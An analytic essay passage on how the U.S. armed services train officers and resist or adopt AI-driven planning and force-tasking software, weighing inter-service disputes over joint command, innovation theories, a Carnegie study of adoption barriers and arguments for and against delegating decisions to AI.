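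In *AI‑Driven Simulation For Officer Training*, Katsarov (2026) argues that current training methods often fail to reproduce the unpredictability of modern battlefields and that adaptive simulations would let cadets practice decisions under uncertainty. The argument is plausible, but comparing officers trained in different ways would provide better evidence.

The Air Force is building some of the necessary technology. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the service asked companies in November 2025 for agents that could represent every entity in a wargame and play against people, alongside them or against each other. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said a year later that the service planned to use AI for both the American and enemy sides.

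These games mainly test new concepts and processes, so they may reach only the small groups of officers who take part. A concept developer might also let agents play each other thousands of times and study the results, while a captain learns more from making the decisions herself. Niewood also said the Air Force did not really know how to incorporate the fog of war, even for its own side. He suggested that simulated personalities for commanders and operators might help. Junior officers need to practice with that kind of uncertainty, so software without it would be a poor way to teach them tactics.

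Simulators for physical skills are further along. B-52 student pilots now practice air refueling in virtual reality before their first live attempt (D'Urso 2026, *U.S. Air Force Uses Virtual Reality to Improve B-52 Air Refueling Training*). The Air Force is extending a virtual refueling trainer called EARL to eight wings (Halldale, *VR Air Refueling Training Spreads Across Air Force*). One aim is to lower fuel costs (Fletcher 2026, *Air Force expands training with EARL, an AI-enhanced simulator*).

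Refueling is easier to teach in a simulator than tactics. A student who drifts out of position can see the mistake at once, and instructors can check the training in a real aircraft a few days later. A tactical simulator has to predict how an enemy will react, and the service may have no chance to check that prediction before a war. EARL is therefore good evidence that the Air Force will buy simulators that save expensive flying hours, but it is little evidence of how well a simulator could teach planning.

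### Longer tours and separate careers

Some officers could get more practice if the Army kept them longer in the posts where they plan. Its 2023 guide already lets officers delay being considered for promotion so they can gain more experience. An extra year as a battalion operations officer would add the kind of practice that automation would reduce most. But it would also delay the next officer's turn in the post, and if software still made 80 percent of the plans, the officer would spend most of the extra year reviewing the software's work.

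The services could instead preserve some experienced planners by concentrating the remaining practice in a small group of specialists. If 100 Army officers each got 61 repetitions under automation, they would have 6,100 in all. Ten of them could become planning specialists and get the full 120 each, and the other 90 would still average about 54, or about seven fewer than under an equal split.

The specialists could test software, teach at the schools and review the most important plans. This would work well in a large headquarters, where a commander can ask them for advice, but it would do little for the isolated junior leader in Clark and colleagues' concept, who would probably have no specialist nearby. Commanders might also stop thinking critically about plans that a specialist had approved.

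The new specialist careers of the mid-2020s are meant to build technical skill. The Air Force announced in February 2024 that it would bring back warrant officers, who pursue technical careers instead of moving through the usual command posts. *Should U.S. Air Force Warrant Officers Attend Professional Military Education?* (Atkinson and Clague, 2025) describes this as part of an effort to develop and keep technical talent. The Army created a specialty for AI and machine learning officers in December 2025. These specialists can build and maintain planning software, but they may know very little about military operations such as river crossings.

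The Army's specialists have some tactical background because officers generally transfer to a new specialty after several years in their original branch. The 2019 guide attributes much of a specialist's value to experience gained by leading soldiers and mastering the basic skills of a branch. Future AI officers would bring less planning experience if software had already taken over the planning in their first posts.

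### Learning to use AI and learning tactics

Most of the new training in 2026 is about using AI. In April, the Department of the Air Force approved a strategy to recruit, train and retain AI talent, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Building Up AI Workforce* (2026). The department also wants all airmen to have basic AI literacy. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* that RAND recommends going further. It would treat AI as a matter of readiness beyond the technical specialties and give officers and warrant officers "just-in-time" training through stackable certificates, short qualifications that build on one another.

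This training addresses a real weakness. The Patriot crews needed to know when their software misclassified aircraft, and officers at Fort Polk needed to know that their software might invent a control measure. Short courses suit this kind of knowledge because the tools change every few months, and a service can update a course whenever it buys new software. They are also cheap compared with a brigade exercise.

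An officer can understand the software well and still approve a bad plan. Someone trained in AI may know that the system uses old fuel data, yet not notice that its proposed route leaves an aircraft without enough fuel to get home. An experienced tanker planner might spot the shortage at once without knowing why the software made the mistake. Reviewers need both kinds of knowledge, but tactical experience takes years to gain, so a service cannot provide it shortly before it is needed.

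The Air Force's experience with AI projects suggests the same. Leonard (2026), in *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central*, writes that the most important capability in many military AI efforts is the expert who knows how to use the model, such as a safety professional with decades of experience. This account comes from inside the program and is based more on experience than on testing, but it raises the question of where the next generation of such experts would come from.

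RAND's certificates could help if the services included tactics in them. To earn one, an officer might have to write a plan unaided, defend it before an instructor and then find the flaws in several machine-made plans. The Army could add the same test to its assessments, which begin before officers are commissioned and continue until they compete for command. By testing captains, it could detect a shortfall in skill about five years after the software arrived, instead of waiting 17 years to see it in battalion commanders. The testing would need to start while most captains still learn to plan by hand, so that the Army has earlier scores for comparison.

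## Why parts of the services resist, and whether they are right

Parts of the services are reluctant to adopt automated planning. Some people want to protect jobs and authority, and some think the software is not ready. The same officer can have both reasons, and an objection can be correct even if it is self-interested.

### Resistance and plain obstacles

People in the services resist automated tasking, by refusing to adopt it or by limiting its use, for four main reasons. They fear for their posts and for the value of skills that took them years to build. Each service wants to control its own forces. Officers doubt that the product works. Commanders do not want to answer for a plan they did not make and cannot check.

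Practical obstacles can delay a system even when everyone wants it. A headquarters cannot use planning software if nobody has a contract to supply it, or if the fuel and readiness records are in databases that do not connect. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army AI program, said that the Army's data were in "pretty tough shape," scattered and unlabeled (Steckler 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*).

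A lack of funding can also hide resistance, because the services choose what to buy. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, says in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall* that the military fields nothing "until a service wants to buy it." He says political leaders can force a program on a service for a while, but the service drops it once they leave. He also says the services cannot afford everything already on their lists. A service that does not fund planning software may dislike it or may need the money for something else. If the service still refuses the software when someone else offers to pay, dislike is the more likely reason.

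### Who would lose authority

The CSBA study's proposal for joint command is the clearest threat to existing authority. A joint force commander now usually works through separate component commanders for air, land and sea. Clark and colleagues would replace them with interdependent joint commanders spread through the force, each controlling a mixture of air, land and sea units.

The air component commander would probably lose the most. If several joint commanders each had some of the aircraft, that officer would have no theater-wide air plan to approve, and the air operations center would lose its main product. The land and maritime commanders would lose similar powers.

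The services would lose influence too. The air component commander normally comes from the service that supplies most of the aircraft, so an Air Force general usually decides how Air Force aircraft fight. Under the proposal, an Army colonel might decide how some of them fight. Clark and colleagues also propose organizing part of the defense budget around missions, such as defeating air defenses, which would reduce each service's control over what it buys.

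Mid-ranking commanders would gain authority, and so would whoever sets the rules the software uses to compare units. If those rules treat the loss of an aircraft as very serious, the system will hold aircraft back, whichever service the commander comes from. The services might then argue about the rules instead of about who commands.

The Air Force has a serious professional objection to dividing up aircraft. In North Africa in 1942 and 1943, American ground commanders kept aircraft tied to their own sectors, and airmen concluded that a single airman should control all the aircraft in a theater. If a theater has 12 jamming aircraft and the most important strike needs eight, a single air commander can send them, but four joint commanders with three each would have to bargain or let software take aircraft from at least two of them to help a third.

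Clark and colleagues would answer, also with good reason, that an enemy will jam communications, so a single air commander might be unable to reach most of the 12. Central control has the advantage over local control only while the links work, so the choice largely depends on how often they would fail. The Air Force's 2021 doctrine already goes part of the way toward local control by calling for centralized command but distributed control.

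Clark and colleagues also concede that small, recombinable units may lack the endurance and people for jobs such as security and disaster relief. Allies might see a dispersed force as a lack of resolve, and an enemy might think it is preparing to attack. Clark and colleagues therefore want a mix of old and new forces and expect the change to be gradual. An officer who opposes replacing every component commander can cite their study.

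### How the services have treated joint tasking

The services have argued about joint control of aircraft for decades. In March 1968, during the siege of Khe Sanh in Vietnam, the American commander put Marine strike aircraft under the direction of an Air Force general. The Marine Corps took its objections to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 1986 the services agreed that a Marine commander would keep control of Marine aircraft. The Marines would offer the joint commander some sorties (individual flights) for purposes such as air defense and long-range attack, plus any others they did not need to support their troops on the ground.

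In the 1991 Gulf War, an Air Force general ran the air campaign through a single daily tasking order. The Marine air commander, Major General Royal Moore, resisted this system. He later explained that he had put many more sorties into the order than he needed and canceled some of them, which left him room to change his plans. The Navy's difficulty was a practical one. Its carriers could not receive the order electronically, so aircraft had to fly copies out to them, although a service keener on joint tasking might have bought the right equipment sooner.

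The Marines were protecting their independence, but they also had a sound tactical reason to resist. They land with less artillery than the Army and rely on aircraft to make up the difference. A planning cycle that starts three days ahead works much better for striking fixed targets than for supporting a company under fire.

Kendall has seen the same instinct in decisions about equipment. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers, is supposed to judge what the whole force needs. In his experience, members mostly came to protect their own service, and approved each other's requests. Such a committee would be poorly suited to building a mosaic force, whose units would need to be designed from the start to work with those of other services.

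Software would not end this kind of maneuvering. A squadron that wanted to keep its drones for its own service's fight could deliberately lose a task by bidding a fitness score of 0.60 instead of 0.90. The commander would see the low score but not the reason for it. People could read and question the list Moore padded, but a false score could go unnoticed among thousands of others. The system could guard against this by taking its data from sensors and maintenance records, if the services agreed to share them.

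### Three theories of innovation

Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed services rarely make large changes on their own and tend to fit new technology into their existing ways of fighting. Major change comes when civilian leaders fear defeat and intervene, often with help from dissenting officers. One of his cases is Britain in the 1930s, where civilians pressed for fighter defenses while the air force's leaders preferred bombers.

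Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) gives civilians a smaller role. He argues that peacetime change comes from respected senior officers who have a new idea of how to win and create a path to promotion for younger officers who practice it. The U.S. Navy's early aviators became influential partly because their leaders made sure that pilots could rise to command. Such change takes about as long as a generation of officers needs to rise through the ranks.

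According to Steckler, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz argues in his adoption-capacity theory that the speed of adoption depends on both how much an organization has to change and how much money it has.

All three theories predict that the services will adopt chatbots quickly but give up their component commanders slowly, if at all. They differ on what would overcome that resistance.

Posen would expect change to come from a defense secretary frightened enough of China to impose joint commanders. Civilian leaders are pushing AI. In the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink tells every leader to champion it and remove barriers. But an order to adopt AI does not require abolishing the air component commander, so a service can obey it in full and keep its structure.

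Rosen would look at promotions. Steckler reports that officers who went through the Army's AI scholar program have had worse promotion outcomes than the Army at large, and ambitious captains will notice that regardless of what the secretary says.

Horowitz's theory best explains the contrast between chatbots and automated tasking software. A chatbot costs little and leaves the organization unchanged, whereas automated tasking might also be cheap to buy but would change who commands whom.

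None of the theories is enough to determine whether the resisters are right. The best-known cases are innovations that turned out to matter, so the officers who opposed them look foolish. Officers who correctly ignored a bad idea get much less attention.

### The Carnegie study of eight barriers

Steckler's study, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August 2026, sorts the causes of slow adoption into eight groups. It draws on interviews and on Steckler's own service as an Army aviation officer. Most of its examples involve autonomous drones, so the third column of this table, on what applies to tasking software, is an inference.

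| Barrier | Example from drones | Effect on tasking software |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough power and computing for full autonomy | Mostly disappears in a headquarters, but poor data and enemy deception remain |
| Cultural inertia | Aviation leaders treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Strong, since the software affects command itself |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices split responsibility for one drone | Similar |
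| Political obstacles | Congress protects old aircraft and ships | Weaker, since fewer factory jobs depend on headquarters |
| Industrial challenges | American firms cannot yet mass-produce cheap drones | Small for the software, large for the many units mosaic warfare needs |
| Testing requirements | New aircraft can need years of trials | Cheaper to run, but harder to score |
| Integration complexities | Units received drones without new doctrine | Strong, since staffs, schools and commands would all change |
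| Oversight constraints | People must approve each use of force | Strong, and partly intended |

Resistance from officers causes the cultural barrier and part of the integration and oversight barriers. Most of the rest would slow even an enthusiastic service. Steckler also thinks testing and oversight are worth keeping in a modernized form.

The study's most useful case for judging resistance is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. In Iraq in 2006, a brigade flew Apaches with several kinds of drones, and its commander says the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army put Shadows into Apache units, but it kept the drones firmly subordinate to the helicopters. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center argued against buying many more drones, because "you start taking away from manned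 platforms."

The aircrews objected instead that the Shadow took too long to launch, could not fly in weather that an Apache could, and gave busy pilots one more thing to manage. Units began to deploy without it. The Army nevertheless kept the program until 2025 and published praise for the pairing even after announcing that the program would end. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing.

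The general's reluctance protected the crewed aircraft on which his branch was built, and the war in Ukraine has since made it look like a mistake. The aircrews' reluctance was sound, and the Army could have saved years by listening to them. A service that treats every doubt as an obstacle would overcome prejudice like the general's, but it would also miss useful information like the aircrews'.

The same could happen with tasking software. If commanders expect praise for using it, staffs may report success while quietly writing their own plans. Steckler recommends anonymous channels for service members to report systems that do not work. The services could also record how often staffs discard the software's plan and why.

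### What commanders say and what users do

Some senior officers have publicly urged caution. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, says troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, according to *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*, a May 2026 Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek. He can imagine AI choosing targets, as long as people are confident it will strike only where they intend. His command's top enlisted leader and its head of acquisition both describe AI as a way to automate routine work.

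Bradley's caution is fairly credible because AI does not obviously threaten his job, and because his boss, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, wants to move fast. But Bradley was talking about the use of lethal force, which is only part of force tasking. He might not object to software that assigns tankers.

Politicians, who have no service careers to protect, have also expressed doubts. Stassis (2026) reports in *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* that the vice president told new officers not to "submit" to AI. In June a Senate committee adopted a measure meant to require "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). These are statements of principle and contain no evidence about how well the software works.

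Responsibility matters more to the person who signs the order. Steckler reports that during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update, uncertain about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, but the captain may have been prudent, since a fault could have led to the loss of the ship and crew. To get captains to accept such updates, the services could first test them on ships outside the fighting and state who is responsible if they fail.

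Tucker similarly reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions, none of which an airman can supply alone. Someone who refuses to use an agent without clear permission may trust the software well enough but doubt that the service would defend the decision afterward.

The uptake of other AI tools seems to contradict this caution. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million military and civilian staff. About two months later, it counted more than a million users. Maven has spread as well. An official quoted by Steckler says that adding the language model Claude raised Maven's output from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

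On one reading, these users are already moving toward automated tasking. An officer who lets a chatbot draft an order will eventually ask it which unit should carry the order out. No general has to approve that request, and after a year of good answers the officer may come to see it as routine. Maven is even closer to automated tasking because it suggests a weapon for each target. On this view, resistance will fade as officers get used to the tools, and the formal argument over who commands will come too late to matter.

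The other reading is that people give up nothing by using a chatbot. An officer can ignore the answer or edit the draft, and still signs the result. Nobody loses a post or control of a squadron. The count of users also includes people who tried the site once, perhaps because a superior told them to, and it does not record what they used it for. Even if a million people used it for help with memos, that would not be evidence that any of them would let software assign their unit to another service's battle.

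The second reading fits GenAI.mil better, and the first fits Maven. Predicting the future of automated tasking from these figures would require knowing how many staffs ask the tools for courses of action and how often those staffs carry them out.

Maven's spread also counts against the claim that officers mainly object to unreliable software. Commands kept adopting it despite the poor accuracy that Kane and Chaudhry report from 2024, even for work where an error can kill civilians. Maven left every commander's authority intact. If commands accept a risky tool that leaves them in charge and reject a safer one that does not, they are probably protecting their authority.

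A reviewer might also have an innocent reason to accept Maven and still distrust automated tasking, since people can check one object at a time more easily than a plan for a whole force. A better comparison would be software that assigns airlift across the services in peacetime, which would put few lives at risk but require the services to share control. Strong opposition to that software would be hard to explain as fear of a lethal mistake.

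### Kendall's rule

The best-known argument for handing decisions over to AI is Kendall's July 2026 call to "let the AI do it" once it is better than a person at deciding whom to kill. Stassis reports that Kendall gave the example of a soldier on a rifle range deciding which pop-up targets to shoot. AI would not get tired or frightened, and he thinks it could be perfect at that task.

Kendall also described flying in an F-16 controlled by AI against an experienced pilot. Both aircraft lost height as they turned, and whenever they reached the exercise's minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, the AI pulled up and immediately resumed the maneuver. He judged the AI to be at least as good as the best pilots.

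His rule has demanding conditions. People must be confident that the AI is better, the service must verify that the AI works as its designers intended, and operators need plenty of practice with it. The AI also has to start out better than people at their best. The DASH experiments did not meet that last condition, because the crews who lost to the software were working outside their normal training.

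Force tasking is also harder to score than a dogfight, because a commander may never learn whether another plan would have done better. Kendall's rule therefore works best for small, repeated decisions with clear results, which are also the narrow uses Cropsey prefers.

But the size of the task is also a reason to automate. While still secretary, Kendall said that future commanders would have to manage hundreds of aircraft and their weapons against as many targets, which would take automation under human supervision, according to Defense Daily's *Automation Critical In Managing Future Fight, Kendall Says*. Even ten aircraft can be paired with ten targets in more than 3.6 million ways. A staff cannot examine them all, so a cautious commander who insists on planning by hand is choosing a method that also has serious defects.

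Kendall and his critics may be closer than they sound. In Task & Purpose, the retired Air Force general David Deptula distinguishes between AI that supports the steps from finding a target to striking it and AI that controls those steps. Kendall's remark about "human oversight" fits the first kind. His July remark goes further, but only after the machine has been shown to work. The practical dispute is over who decides when that has been shown, since a company selling the system will be satisfied sooner than the officer who has to rely on it.

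Supporters of automation also have interests at stake. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) quotes an executive of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, who wants people eventually to start the process and then stay outside it. Patt, one of the CSBA study's three researchers, also ran a commercial robotics and AI company. This does not make either man wrong, but it is inconsistent to dismiss a battle manager's doubts as self-interest while accepting a supplier's enthusiasm without question.

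### Telling self-interest from sound doubt

Armed forces have suffered in war both from resisting new weapons and from adopting them too soon. Steckler writes that Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small piloted drones because they looked too crude, and accepted them only when frontline soldiers demanded them. The United States, by contrast, rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Hawley's unheeded warning about Patriot's automatic mode also came from inside the Army.

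An objection from an officer with a stake in the outcome is weaker evidence than one from an officer without a stake, but it is still evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new systems have a serious defect. Officers whose posts are at risk object to 90 percent of the defective systems and 60 percent of the good ones. Officers with nothing to lose object to 70 percent of the defective systems and 20 percent of the good ones. An objection from a threatened officer then raises the chance of a defect from 50 to 60 percent, while one from an unthreatened officer raises it to about 78 percent. Support from a threatened officer is stronger evidence than support from an unthreatened one, because it lowers the chance of a defect to 20 percent rather than about 27 percent. If an air operations center planner wants software that threatens his or her own post, that is therefore especially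 good evidence for the software.

The content of an objection is often more revealing than the objector's motives. If a planner says that the software ignores cloud cover, somebody can test for that fault and repair it, but no test could settle the claim that war is an art and that no machine will ever understand it. If the developers fix the cloud problem and the planner raises a new objection after every fix, self-interest becomes the better explanation, unless each new objection proves valid.

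Doubters with sound objections should also want a trial, since it would prove them right. An officer who tries to prevent one, or sets conditions that no human staff could meet, is probably protecting an interest. So is anyone who demands near-perfect software without asking how often the present staff gets it wrong. Supporters deserve the same suspicion when they resist independent testing or refuse to publish their failures.

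How people act when their own lives are at risk is also good evidence. The crews who left their Shadows behind were not promoted for it. If battle managers in combat switched the software off, or switched it on against orders, a service could learn more from that than from a survey.

The services could test the component-commander dispute in a separate trial, running the same campaign several times in a large exercise, half the time with component commanders and half with interdependent joint commanders. Both arrangements would use the same planning software, so that the trial compared only the commands. The organizers would cut communications in some runs. Before the start, each service would write down what it expected to happen and what result would change its mind.

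If the Air Force is right about massing aircraft, the component commanders should do better while communications work, and the joint commanders should do better after communications fail if Clark and colleagues are right. If a service named beforehand the conditions under which it would change, and still refused once they were met, that would show its objection was mainly about control.
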